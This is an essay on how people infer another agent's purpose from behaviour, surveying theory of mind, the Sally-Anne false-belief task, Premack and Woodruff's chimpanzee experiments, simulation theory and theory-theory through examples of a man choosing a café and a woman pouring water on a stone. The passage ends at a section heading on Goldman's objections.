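# Understanding other minds by empathy and simulation: how people infer an agent's purpose from its behaviour

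## The problem of inferring a purpose from behaviour

In philosophy and psychology, mindreading means attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to an agent in order to explain or predict what it does. Most people do this all day without noticing. Researchers also call much the same ability "mentalizing", "folk psychology" or "theory of mind", a term that the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced in a paper on chimpanzees. They thought it beyond question that purpose or intention is the state humans attribute to one another most widely.

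A purpose, or goal, is the outcome an agent acts to bring about. Behaviour is the part a camera could record. To desire something is to want it to be so, and to believe something is to take it to be so, correctly or not. People desire many things they never act to bring about, so a desire is not always a purpose. According to Malle (2005), in *Three Puzzles of Mindreading*, adults ordinarily count an action as intentional only if the agent desires an outcome, believes the action will lead to it, intends to perform the action, and is aware of carrying out that intention while acting.

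Much of social life doesn't require mindreading. Lavelle, in *Mindreading and Social Cognition*, gives the examples of a zebra crossing and a bus queue, where it is enough to know how people in that position ought to behave. Mindreading starts to matter when no rule covers the situation or what someone does in it.

### A café and a stone

A man walks past a café with free tables and goes into another ten minutes further on. Nobody watching finds this strange. Perhaps he prefers the coffee there or is meeting someone, and a friend of his could probably say which.

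A woman comes out of her house every morning, fills a jug at the tap, pours the water slowly over a stone by the gate and goes back in. The stone is not dirty and nothing grows on it. An observer can describe everything she does and still not know its purpose. People then often resort to calling her crazy or saying that she acts on faith.

After watching the woman with the jug for a month, her neighbour can predict tomorrow's pouring with near certainty. He is extrapolating a habit, and he knows no more about her purpose than he did on the first day. Lavelle notes that being able to predict behaviour does not entail being able to explain it. An animal that recognises another as a threat can run away without knowing why the other is dangerous. She suspects that early mindreading researchers tacitly assumed explanation would follow from prediction, but the neighbour's case is a counterexample.

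Even describing her neutrally takes some effort, because saying that she "waters" or "washes" the stone already attributes a purpose to her. Malle treats this as a puzzle about mindreading, since observers use behaviour to work out mental states and also use mental states to work out what the behaviour is. Tears mean something different at a funeral than after a joke, and to recognise a funeral, an onlooker has to grasp what the people present take the occasion to be. Malle's answer is that observers can recognise some behaviour without first working out mental states. Infants can pick out reaching and grasping, and they can tell intentional from unintentional movement by outward cues, such as the smoothness of walking down stairs rather than falling down them, or the way an agent tries a second route when the first one fails. These cues are enough to show that the woman pours the water deliberately,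 but not why she does it. As Malle puts it, the observer of an intentional act knows that some desire and some beliefs were involved, but not which ones.

### Forward prediction and backward inference

Forward prediction means inferring what an agent will do from its assumed goals and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes there are none at home and some at the local grocery store. Anyone who knows this can work out where he is heading when he leaves the house and meet him there.

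Backward inference goes from what the agent did to the goals and beliefs that produced it. It is harder than forward inference because many different pairs of belief and desire would produce the same act. Any of the following would lead the man to walk past the near café and into the far one.

| What he wants | What he believes |
|---|---|
| A good espresso | The far café makes a better one |
| To see a friend | She is waiting in the far café |
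| To avoid a former colleague | The colleague works in the near café |
| To spend as little as possible | The near café has raised its prices (it has not) |
| Some exercise before he sits down | The far café is ten minutes away |

The list could go on indefinitely, because almost any desire would make the walk sensible if the man also held the right belief. Even a man who wants to sit down as soon as possible will walk past the nearer café if he thinks all its tables are reserved. His behaviour therefore rules out some combinations of belief and desire, but almost no belief or desire on its own. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and it can be stated exactly in mathematical models of rational choice.

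Forward prediction can fail too. Steve may run into a friend and forget about the banana. But we soon discover that the prediction was wrong, when he doesn't turn up at the store, whereas a wrong reading of the man in the café can last for years because it fits everything anyone has seen him do. To narrow down the possible purposes, we need evidence that distinguishes between them. If he still walks to the far café when his friend is abroad, the friend was not the reason, or not the only one.

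Some mental states are easier to infer than others. Malle separates perceptions and emotions, which are often effects of a situation, from desires, beliefs and intentions, which mostly cause behaviour. A loud bang startles nearly everyone, so an observer who heard it can infer the fright without looking at the person. Desires and beliefs vary far more between people, and to infer them an observer needs to see the agent's behaviour and know something about the agent's past actions and dispositions.

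This helps to explain why observers can easily find a purpose for the man's walk to the café but not for the woman's pouring water on the stone, even though the walk carries no more information about his mind than the pouring does about hers. Observers already have a stock of ordinary reasons for choosing one café over another, and any of those will do in most cases. For the pouring, they have to invent a reason. She may have promised a dying relative, be testing a sealant, or believe that the water keeps illness out of the house. Each of these would explain the pouring as well as "he likes the coffee" explains the walk, but few observers would have thought of any of them beforehand.

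### Putting oneself in the other's place

An old suggestion is that the observer should imagine being the woman at the gate. This calls for cognitive empathy, which means grasping another person's point of view. It doesn't require sympathy, which is concern for that person's welfare. A chess player can ask what she would do in her opponent's place without caring about the opponent's welfare, and a swindler can do the same with a victim.

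The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* points out that writers often use "cognitive empathy" for any way of knowing what someone thinks or feels, including inferring that a person is sad from a doctor's diagnosis of depression. But "empathy" on its own suggests something narrower, a knowledge of the other from the inside. It is disputed whether people usually have or need such inside knowledge, so it is safer to use "cognitive empathy" to mean knowing what someone thinks or feels, by whatever method.

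The idea that people understand others through empathy is much older than the word "empathy". David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another", and twenty years later Adam Smith noticed how readily onlookers mimic the movements of the person they are watching. Both called this sympathy, by which they meant the sharing of thoughts and feelings in general, not just pity.

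In the nineteenth century the question became one of method. Wilhelm Dilthey, a German philosopher of history and the human sciences, held that "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul", and called this understanding from within *Verstehen*. Later readers often took the term to mean imagining oneself in someone else's place. That is a little unfair, since nineteenth-century writers in this tradition also expected the interpreter to test the reliability of the sources and to study how people of the period used their words. In the twentieth century, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that empathy may suggest an explanation but cannot justify one, because discovering that one would have acted in the same way does not establish that people in that situation generally do. In the café example, an observer who imagines himself walking on for better coffee has found a candidate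 purpose for the table above but has not yet given any reason to prefer it.

Theodor Lipps, a German philosopher writing in the early 1900s, proposed that someone who sees an angry face has an instinctive tendency to imitate it, and that the imitation stirs up anger in the observer. Because the observer is unaware of this tendency, he experiences the anger as being in the other person's face. Lipps called this *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", a word he took from the theory of art. The psychologist Edward Titchener translated it as "empathy" in 1909.

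Lipps meant this to replace the argument from analogy, then the standard account of how we know other minds. According to that argument, a certain mental state causes me to behave in a certain way, and similar behaviour has similar causes, so another person who behaves that way is in the same state. Lipps objected that this requires me to start from my own anger and arrive at an anger that is not mine, when I cannot learn from my own case what that would be. The objection is good, but his own theory may not escape it, because he never properly explained why feeling into another person is more than projecting oneself onto him. Someone who "feels into" the woman at the gate may only be attributing to her the reasons he would have for pouring water.

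### Sarah and the bananas

Premack and Woodruff studied this problem experimentally by asking whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind, that is, whether it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because whoever imputes them can use them to predict behaviour.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with years of laboratory training. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach in one of four ways. The trainer froze the last five seconds of the tape, gave her two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not give the answer away. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to lift cement blocks off a box before moving it. In later tests she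 picked a key for a man locked in a cage and a burning paper wick for a man shivering beside a dead heater. When she had to choose between good and useless versions of the same object, such as an intact, a twisted and a broken key, she made one error in eight choices.

Premack and Woodruff could rule out that Sarah was matching objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, because every scene in the banana problems contained the same objects. They admitted that the first experiment could not rule out that she was completing familiar sequences of events. They thought she attributed to the man a purpose and some knowledge of how to achieve it. They also considered what they called the empathy alternative, in which Sarah put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do there. To test this, they varied the actor. With Keith, her favourite trainer, she chose the photograph with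 the good outcome eight times out of eight. With "Bill", whom she did not much like, she chose it twice out of eight, and otherwise chose photographs such as one of him lying under the cement blocks. They concluded that she was not just choosing what she would do herself, since her choices depended on who the actor was.

The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Sarah could have worked out what Bill needed by imagining herself in his cage and then, disliking him, picked the photograph in which he does not get it. Premack and Woodruff themselves thought she might be choosing what she would like to see happen. If so, the result is better evidence of her feelings about Bill than of how she interpreted his behaviour. They also tested whether she attributed different abilities to different people, using an adult and a four-year-old as actors, but she chose the correct solution five times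 out of six for each.

### Where will Sally look?

The philosophers Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman raised a more basic objection. As Lavelle recounts it, they observed that Sarah needed to think only about possible states of the world, not about how her trainers represented it. An animal that knows keys open cages will pick the key, whatever it thinks the man believes. As long as the man's beliefs are true, an animal can reach the same answer from the facts as from his beliefs, so a proper test needs an agent with a false belief.

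The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed such a test for children in 1983, now called the false-belief task. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, produced the best-known version, with two dolls:

1. The experimenter introduces Sally and Anne and checks that the child knows which is which.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
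3. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?"
5. Two control questions follow: where the marble really is, and where it was in the beginning.

The right answer is the basket. A child who points to the box makes an egocentric error, treating his own knowledge as if it were Sally's. The control questions help identify children who might fail only because they had lost track of the marble. In a second round the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, which guarded against children who favoured one location.

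Of 27 typically developing children, who were about four and a half on average, 23 passed both rounds. So did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children, whose average age was nearly twelve and whose mental age was higher than that of the other groups. Every child answered the control questions correctly, and the 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to use a theory of mind. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one question, and they said that the four who passed deserved further study.

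Typically developing children in Western Europe and North America switch from the wrong answer to the right one at around their fourth birthday. What changes in them is less certain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, Alan Leslie, who co-wrote the Sally and Anne study, later argued that younger children already have the concept of belief but fail because they cannot yet suppress the default assumption that people believe what is true.

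The Sally-Anne task also tests the easier inference, from purpose to behaviour. In asking the question, the experimenter tells the child that Sally is looking for her marble, so the child only has to work out where she will look, given that purpose and her false belief. A child who came in late and saw Sally rummaging in an empty basket would have to work out why she was doing it. Sally might think the marble is there, but she might also be looking for something else, or pretending to search so that Anne will not guess she knows about the box. A child can do very well on the standard question and have little idea how to choose among these explanations.

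There are four competing accounts of how people recognise the purpose of an agent's behaviour. According to simulation theory, we understand others mainly by running our own mental processes on the situation we assume they are in. According to theory-theory, we apply a body of knowledge, much of it tacit, about how minds work. On the rationality account, we assume that people act sensibly to achieve their goals, given their beliefs, and look for the goals and beliefs that would make their actions sensible. Defenders of the interaction account doubt that we usually infer hidden mental states at all. They think we grasp most purposes through perception, engagement with the other person and shared practices.

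## The view that we simulate other people's minds

Simulation theory took its modern form in 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently published papers against the idea that people use a theory to understand one another. Alvin Goldman argued for the simulation view in 1989 and later wrote its fullest defence, *Simulating Minds* (2006).

*Replication and Functionalism* (Heal 2003, first published in 1986) contrasts simulation with treating people as we treat stars, clouds or geological formations, which we watch from outside while forming hypotheses about what is hidden inside. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, who oppose simulation theory, illustrated the difference with an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how it will behave in bad weather can calculate from its specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and see what it does. Someone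 simulating another person doesn't need to build a model, because their own mind can serve as one.

The main argument for the view is that simulation is economical. Everyone already has some means of making decisions, so it would be wasteful to store separate information about what people decide. Such information also seems insufficient in many cases. Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, asks whether a runner in a hundred-metre race will go round a puddle on the track or straight through it. "People avoid puddles" doesn't settle it, and few of us have watched enough runners to have a better rule. But we can easily imagine being in the race, and we notice at once that it matters whether this is a practice run. The brain may not use the most economical method, so the argument gives only an initial reason to favour simulation theory.

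### Running one's own decisions on another's situation

Gordon's 1986 paper starts from the way people predict their own actions. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes Gordon's example of someone who imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks, "What shall I do now?" She makes up only the footsteps. She still believes that such a sound would be unlikely without an intruder, and that an intruder would be awful, and she reaches an answer much as she would reach a real decision. To predict another person's actions, she does the same but adjusts for the ways that person differs from her.

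Suppose a friend of the man who walks past the near café knows that he wants a good espresso and thinks the far café makes a better one. She also knows that the far café has closed for the day, which he doesn't. To predict where he will go, she

1. imagines wanting the espresso and believing that the far café makes the better one;
2. keeps her own knowledge and preferences out of it, including the fact that the café is shut;
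3. lets her own decision-making work on what she has imagined, but "off-line", so that she reaches a decision without getting up and walking anywhere;
4. attributes that decision to him.

She predicts that he will walk to the far café and find the door locked.

The hard part of simulating another person is setting aside one's own point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulationists think that an observer who makes no adjustments attributes her own current mental states to the other person. This works well enough when both are in the same situation and want similar things. But suppose an acquaintance is about to vote, and candidate A seems to us the obvious choice. We may recall things he has said, or how he dresses and what he does for entertainment, and use these to imagine being him, as an actor would with a part. The person we imagine might well vote for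 B. Imagining him this way requires us to hold back our own preferences, which takes effort, so simulationists expect people to make many egocentric errors. Psychologists have tested this prediction in a long series of experiments.

The simulation doesn't have to end in a definite decision. We often have only a rough idea of what someone will do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that imagining ourselves in their position may just make some actions look attractive and others unattractive. We are surprised if they then do one of the unattractive ones.

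### From the act back to the purpose

All of this is forward prediction. Decision-making turns beliefs and desires into decisions, and it can't be run in reverse to work out the desire from the decision.

Simulationists get round this by trial and error. In 1986 Gordon called the method "hypothetico-practical inference", by analogy with a scientist who forms a hypothesis, deduces what she should observe if it is true, and checks. The observer of an action also starts with a hypothesis, but she acts on it in imagination and compares the result with what the other person did. Gordon later described this as a gradual move from projecting one's own view onto someone to projecting oneself into that person's view. The observer first assumes that the other person sees things as she does, then corrects the assumption wherever it leads her to expect something he doesn't do.

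An observer who sees the man in the street might guess that he wants coffee as soon as possible. She imagines wanting that in front of a café with free tables, and finds that she would go in. He walks on, so she rejects that guess. She would walk on too if she wanted good coffee and thought it was better further along, so that may be his purpose. But she would also walk on if she were meeting a friend there. Simulation has helped her rule out the first purpose, but not choose between the other two.

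The neighbour of the woman who waters the stone can use the same method. If he imagines testing a sealant, he would bend down to see how the water ran off, and probably come back later to check. She pours and goes straight indoors, so she is probably not testing one. If he imagines having promised a dying relative to water the stone, or believing that the water keeps illness out of the house, he would behave much as she does.

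But the neighbour had to think of these possibilities before he could try them out. Gordon's (2025) discussion of emotions in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* suggests where such candidates come from. If we see someone looking frightened, we look around for something frightening, and we use our own capacity for fear to find it. If a competitor for an award is beaming beside a list of winners, I shift to her point of view and expect to see her name on the list, not mine. In the same way, an observer outside the near café may hear the music, want to get away from it, and so think of a reason for the man to keep walking. But nothing about the stone makes the neighbour at the gate want to pour water on it, so his own reactions don't suggest a purpose to test.

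### Deliberate imagining and automatic mirroring

Goldman calls the deliberate simulation described so far "high-level" and distinguishes it from "low-level" simulation, which is automatic and usually unconscious. The first evidence for low-level simulation came from a discovery about monkeys.

In the late 1980s Giacomo Rizzolatti and his team in Parma were recording single neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques. Some of the neurons fired when the monkey grasped an object, whichever hand it used, which suggested that their firing was related to the goal of the movement rather than to particular muscles. A few years later the team noticed, by luck, that some of these neurons also fired when the monkey stood still between trials and watched an experimenter set out the objects. The team named these cells mirror neurons. In 1998 Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese connected the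 discovery with simulation theory, because the monkey's brain seemed to be reusing the neurons it used for its own actions to register someone else's.

The recordings show that these neurons are active while a monkey watches an action, but not that the monkey understands the action because of this activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose review goes up to 2017, nobody had tested whether monkeys with a disrupted mirror system have trouble understanding actions, and the evidence from people with brain damage was inconclusive. Gergely Csibra and Pierre Jacob have suggested that understanding comes before mirroring. In Jacob's version, the observer first works out the intention by some other means, then uses mirroring to anticipate the next movement.

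Goldman considers the evidence from emotions more robust. In 2003 Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched films of disgusted faces and then while they inhaled foul smells, and the left anterior insula responded to both. Huntington's disease damages this system. People with the disease have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although they can see faces well and know what disgust is. This is good evidence for simulation in this one task. But they recognise disgust normally from visual clues other than faces, so the philosopher Luca Barlassina concluded that we use both simulation and theory to recognise it.

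Even if mirroring works as Gallese and Goldman think, it explains little of how we infer purposes. Through mirroring, the neighbour might recognise that the woman is tilting the jug to pour, but not why she is pouring, because she would tilt it the same way whether she was keeping a promise or testing a sealant.

### Resemblance or reuse

Simulationists also disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and Tom, who has no banana in front of him, pictures one. Tom's image seems to simulate Lisa's experience, and the simplest explanation is that it resembles her experience. But her experience resembles his image just as much, and it would be odd to say that she is simulating him. Goldman therefore added the condition that the simulating state must have resemblance as one of its functions. This is plausibly one of the functions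 of picturing things, but not of seeing them.

Susan Hurley, another philosopher sympathetic to simulation, objected that defining simulation by resemblance still doesn't separate it from theory. A person with an enormous knowledge of vision might reason her way to an image of a banana, and it would resemble Lisa's experience as closely as Tom's image does. Hurley proposed that Tom is simulating because he reuses the mechanism he sees with for something other than seeing. Goldman replied that if Tom used that mechanism to picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looked at her banana, he would not be simulating her experience. The obvious compromise is to require both resemblance and reuse, and Goldman seems to have moved towards it.

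Heal objected to including mechanisms in the definition of simulation. Suppose people had two decision-making mechanisms that followed the same logic, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones. Someone who imagined another person's decision would not be reusing the mechanism that makes her own decisions, yet she might still seem to be simulating. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft answered that one mechanism is a simpler hypothesis than two, and that our real beliefs plainly affect what we decide in imagination, which would be hard to explain if the two mechanisms did not interact.

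The evidence for reuse is strongest for vision. Patients who cannot see the left half of a scene after brain damage also leave out the left half when they imagine one, and people's eyes move in much the same way when they picture something as when they look at it. There is little direct evidence for beliefs, so simulationists rely instead on the argument that reusing an old mechanism would have taken less evolutionary change than building a new one. This is a weakness because an observer inferring someone's purpose has to simulate beliefs and desires far more than sights.

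### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. We conclude that he thinks Fido enjoys watching television. Goldman explains this in three stages. First, we imagine believing what Tom believes, and our own reasoning produces the imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching television. Then we notice this state in ourselves by introspection and classify it as a belief. Finally, we judge that Tom has it.

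This comes close to the argument from analogy that Lipps wanted to replace. Peter Carruthers, a defender of theory-theory, pointed out that if we could read others only by first reading ourselves, there ought to be creatures that recognise only their own mental states, and people who have lost the ability to read others but can still introspect normally. He argues that nobody has found either.

Gordon leaves introspection out of his account. He thinks I can imagine being Tom, and not only imagine myself in Tom's situation, so that "I" refers to Tom while I pretend. I can then find out whether Tom believes that Fido enjoys watching television without looking inward. I ask, from Tom's point of view, whether Fido enjoys it, and the answer gives me Tom's belief. We learn about our own beliefs in the same way. To find out whether I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, I ask whether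 it is bigger rather than inspect my mind for a belief about it.

Carruthers allows that this may work for beliefs but doesn't see how it could tell us about goals, decisions or intentions. That objection is serious for anyone interested in purposes. Gordon's footsteps example is a partial answer, because the person who imagines the intruder ends by declaring "I shall now...", and she does so by deciding what to do rather than by examining herself. But this covers only what she would do next, and it isn't obvious how she would discover a long-term goal this way.

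Heal's version is different in kind, because she doesn't think its central claim needs experimental support. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal 1994), she suggests that the ability to think about someone's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about. Most people in the debate take for granted that the two are separate, so that a person could know a great deal about bank rates and nothing about thoughts about bank rates, or the reverse. But to work out what a banker will conclude from the latest figures, I have to think about the figures. Heal later called this thinking about the same subject matter "co-cognition", and she holds that it is true a priori that it has a substantial part in our understanding of one another.

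Her claim is hard to deny, but it applies to fewer cases than Goldman's, only those where one thought leads to another because of what the thoughts are about. If I know that you have taken a certain drug and I want to know how it will affect your mood, I can't find out by thinking about the drug as you do. I need information about what such drugs do to people. Similarly, if the woman at the gate pours the water because of a compulsion and not for any reason, her neighbour couldn't work that out by thinking about water and stones.

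### Starting from a shared world

Gordon has since rebuilt his theory around inverse planning, the mathematical model in which an observer works backwards from an action to the goals of a roughly rational planner. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who developed it, suppose that the observer has a theory of how people plan and runs that theory in reverse. But they acknowledge that their data fit equally well with the observer running his own planning process in reverse. Gordon asks why the brain should keep a model of a planning system when it has the system itself. He also points to experiments in which watching someone else move interferes with one's own movements, especially if the other person is reaching for a visible goal. This suggests that acting and watching draw on the same resources, but sharing resources for controlling movement wouldn't show that we also use one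 system to choose our own goals and identify other people's.

The most original part of Gordon's restatement is what he calls agent-neutral coding. Suppose we see a woman step aside to avoid a puddle. In Goldman's account, we would find that we believe there is a puddle and then attribute a similar belief to her. Gordon thinks that the brain registers the puddle without marking it as a fact for us or for her, and uses this both to plan our own steps and to explain hers. He compares it to video compression, in which each frame begins as a copy of the previous one and only the differences need recording.

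Other people sometimes don't know facts that we know. If a man looking at his phone walks straight into the puddle, we treat him as ignorant of it just by disconnecting it from our planning on his behalf. To attribute a false belief, we also have to replace the missing fact. In the Sally and Anne test, a child would have to disconnect the marble's move to the box and then plan as if the marble were still in the basket. Attributing knowledge takes neither step, because we leave the facts as they are. Gordon thinks this explains why some animals and young children can attribute knowledge but not belief, while none can attribute belief but not knowledge.

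Gordon is surely right that we usually explain actions by facts. We say that she stepped aside because there was a puddle, and we say "because she thought there was a puddle" only if we suspect there wasn't one. But Saxe, who favours the theory-based approach, told him that she agrees, so the point doesn't favour either theory. Gordon replies that she has to add an extra assumption to her theory, that other people start from the same facts as we do. His own theory already implies this, he argues, because a single planning system will use the same facts for everyone unless something changes them.

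Gordon admits that this strategy suits small groups whose members live in the same place and care about much the same things. With people from a distant culture, the observer would have to make so many corrections that the shared starting point might be of little use. The same problem can arise between neighbours. The neighbour and the woman with the jug see the same tap and stone, but none of the facts they share gives anyone a reason to pour.

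### Dennett's suspension bridge

In 1987 Daniel Dennett argued that simulating another person's mind is really a way of applying a theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind will depend on how much he knows about physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. His predictions would still come entirely from what he knew about how people think, and the pretence would add nothing.

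Goldman replied that a person and a bridge are so unlike that only a theory can connect them, but that two people are alike enough for one to simulate the other without a theory. According to the conditions Davies quotes from him, one person's simulation of another will be accurate if she starts in the same mental states as he does, or in relevantly similar ones, and both then go through the same process. She doesn't need to know how the process works. Frank Jackson objected that she must at least assume that other people are like her, which is already a small theory of human psychology. But the simulation requires only that people be alike, whether or not she believes they are.

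This seems to me a sufficient answer to Dennett.

A subtler version of the objection remains, and it depends on what counts as having a theory. Most theory-theorists think our theory of mind is tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. On a common definition, a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its principles, some part of her plays the corresponding role in getting from premises to conclusions. Her own decision-making could easily meet that definition. Davies hoped to avoid this by specifying what the simulator imagines. If she imagines "I believe that the café is open", she is already thinking about mental states, and the mechanism that takes her to "I intend to go in" might well embody a psychological theory. If she just imagines that the café is open and decides to go in, the mechanism deals only with facts about the café.

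Heal doesn't think this helps, because the simulator still begins with a thought about what someone else believes and ends with a thought about what that person will do. She imagines a person who could disconnect her own heart, subject it to the pretend exertion of climbing three flights of stairs, and use the resulting rate of 120 beats per minute as a prediction about somebody else. The size of the heart and the resilience of its muscle would each contribute to the answer, just as separate principles would in a theory of hearts. So by the usual definition, the person would have a tacit theory of hearts just because she could use her own heart this way. Heal concludes that if the dispute is about mechanisms in the brain, there may be little to dispute unless someone gives "theory" a narrower meaning.

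But her example also shows a difference that holds however we define "theory". A stored theory of hearts could be false or partly forgotten, and so mislead its owner even if everyone's heart were the same. Using your own heart as a model for someone else's misleads you only when the other heart is different.

### The likeness that simulation needs

A simulation can go wrong in two ways, one for each of Goldman's conditions. The observer may start from the wrong beliefs and desires, as the friend would if she forgot that the man doesn't know the far café is shut. She can correct that by learning more about him. Or she may start from the right ones and still go wrong, because his mind turns beliefs and desires into decisions differently from hers. Learning more about what he believes and wants won't correct this second error. She would need to know something about how his mind works, and simulation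 was meant to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher doubts that simulation could be reliable at all, given how much people's motives and beliefs vary. Simulationists reply that people start from different motives and beliefs but see, reason and choose in very similar ways. The two minds only need to be alike in the process the observer is relying on. Someone who hates coffee can work out which café a coffee drinker will choose, provided that both tend to go where they expect to get what they want.

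A failed simulation, however, doesn't show which condition was missing. Suppose the neighbour at the gate has tried every belief and desire he can think of, and none would lead him to pour water on a stone each morning. He may not yet have thought of what the woman believes, or she may make decisions differently from him.

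## The view that we apply a theory of how minds work

Someone who sees a glass slide towards the edge of a table expects it to fall and probably break. She relies on knowledge of how objects behave, which she might struggle to put into words, rather than on imagining being the glass. Theory-theorists think we understand people in much the same way. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) define the view as the claim that we usually predict and explain behaviour by using stored information, some of which may be wrong, about psychological processes.

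The idea owes much to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who in 1956 imagined a community that could talk about behaviour but not about thoughts. One member, Jones, suggests that people also have silent inner episodes, similar to speech, which explain what they do. In the 1970s David Lewis made the idea more exact by proposing to collect the platitudes everyone accepts about how mental states relate to perception, behaviour and each other. "Belief" then means whatever plays the role those platitudes give to belief, just as "electron" means whatever plays the role physicists give to electrons.

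### From a situation to an act, and back

A theory of this sort needs three kinds of generalisation. All of them hold only for the most part.

| What it connects | Generalisation | The man and the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| A situation to a mental state | People who look at something in good light usually come to believe it is there | He glanced through the window of the near café, so he knows it has free tables |
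| One mental state to another | People who want something, and believe an action will get it for them, tend to form an intention to act | He wants a good espresso and thinks the far café makes one, so he intends to go there |
| A mental state to behaviour | People who intend to do something, and can, usually try | He walks on |

Someone who knows the man's situation and desires can work down the table to predict what he will do, but working back up from his walk doesn't give a single answer, because many desires would have led to it. Theory-theorists therefore treat this backward inference as a search for the best explanation. The observer compares the explanations her theory allows and prefers the one that accounts for most of what she has seen with the fewest added assumptions.

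The man might have thought that all the tables in the near café were reserved. But he looked in and there were no signs on them, so the observer would have to assume some reason for his mistake. He might be meeting a friend in the far café, but then he would probably look round when he arrived, and instead he goes straight to the counter. The observer settles on "He prefers the coffee" because it needs no extra assumptions. She may still be wrong, since the friend could be late.

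This partly answers Hempel's complaint about empathy, that discovering what I would do doesn't establish what people generally do. A true generalisation about people is the kind of evidence he wanted.

The neighbour of the woman with the jug has no generalisation connecting any desire with pouring water on stones. He does believe, more broadly, that people who test a product stop once they have their answer, and that people who believe a ritual keeps illness away are anxious when they miss it, especially when someone in the house is already ill. So he can watch what happens when the water company cuts off the supply for a week. If she carries water up from the river and looks frightened on the day she can't, fear of illness explains her behaviour much better than testing a sealant does. If she were keeping a promise, she might also go to the river, but she would have no reason to pour more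 whenever a child has a cough.

### Minds unlike one's own

The neighbour could reason like this without ever having wanted to water a stone. This is the main advantage of theory-theory over simulation, which depends on the two minds being alike. People can use a theory to describe a mind that works quite differently from their own.

Heal's cases of the drug and the compulsion, which co-cognition could not handle, therefore pose no special difficulty for a theory-theorist. The neighbour may have learned that some people repeat an act because leaving it undone makes them unbearably anxious, even when they know that it achieves nothing. He can then suppose that the woman pours to get relief, even though pouring would not relieve him.

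The theory we apply may be false, and the philosopher Paul Churchland thinks it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), he regards it as a stagnant research programme, and critics like him compare it to the old explanation of disease by witches. If he were right that beliefs and desires don't exist, an observer trying to infer someone's purpose would be looking for something that isn't there. That is a lot to conclude from the theory's faults, since people can be badly mistaken about what a desire is and still work out where to find their friends.

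### Little scientists and innate modules

Theory-theorists disagree about where the theory comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children construct it much as scientists do, by making predictions and revising the theory when the predictions fail. Wellman suggests that younger children think of a belief as a copy of the world, and that at about four they come to see it as a representation, which can be wrong. On Gopnik and Wellman's account, children would use the same general ability to learn about physics or biology. If they are right, children's concepts themselves should change as they grow, and children who meet different evidence should learn things at different times or in a different order.

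Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen think instead that the basic machinery is innate. Leslie starts from pretend play. An eighteen-month-old can watch her mother talk into a banana without becoming confused about bananas or telephones, so she must somehow grasp that her mother is pretending. Leslie attributes this to a specialised mechanism that takes in people's behaviour and produces descriptions such as "Sally believes of her marble that it is in the basket". He thinks children under four fail the false-belief task only because they can't yet suppress the default answer, so he expects much younger children to pass a less demanding version. Damage to the mechanism should also impair mindreading without impairing general intelligence.

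Both sides have evidence. The autistic children who failed the Sally-Anne task, despite a higher mental age than the other groups, fit the modular version. So do the results of nonverbal tests that Spaulding describes in *What is Mindreading?*. In these tests, an infant watches an actor hide a toy, and then something happens that leaves the actor with a true or false belief about where it is. Infants of 15 to 18 months look longer when the actor then reaches for a place where she shouldn't expect to find the toy. Longer looking is a sign of surprise, but it is rather indirect evidence that infants have the concept of belief. Cecilia Heyes thinks the infants may just be responding to novelty, and Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill think they track something simpler than beliefs.

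Differences between cultures are easier to explain if children learn from evidence. In studies of more than 500 preschool children in the USA, Canada, Australia and Germany, 80% mastered five ideas in the same order: that people can want different things, that they can believe different things, that they may not know a fact, that they may believe something false, and that they may hide what they feel. Chinese and Iranian children understood ignorance before differences of belief, perhaps because their parents talk to them differently about other people. Some modularists allow experience to trigger and tune the module, so the finding is harder for them to explain but doesn't refute their view.

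Leslie (2000) also argued that the concept of belief must come before any theory about it. Children form opinions about what makes beliefs false, just as people form opinions about ghosts, but they need the concept of belief to have such opinions. The concept need not be innate, though, because a child might acquire it together with the theory, as biologists did with the gene.

The module would be of limited help to someone trying to discover a purpose, because a module in Jerry Fodor's strict sense has no access to the rest of what its owner knows. The neighbour might use it to recognise that the woman means to pour the water. But to work out why, he has to know about her family, local customs and perhaps the drying time of sealants, and that knowledge lies outside the module.

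### Goldman's objections

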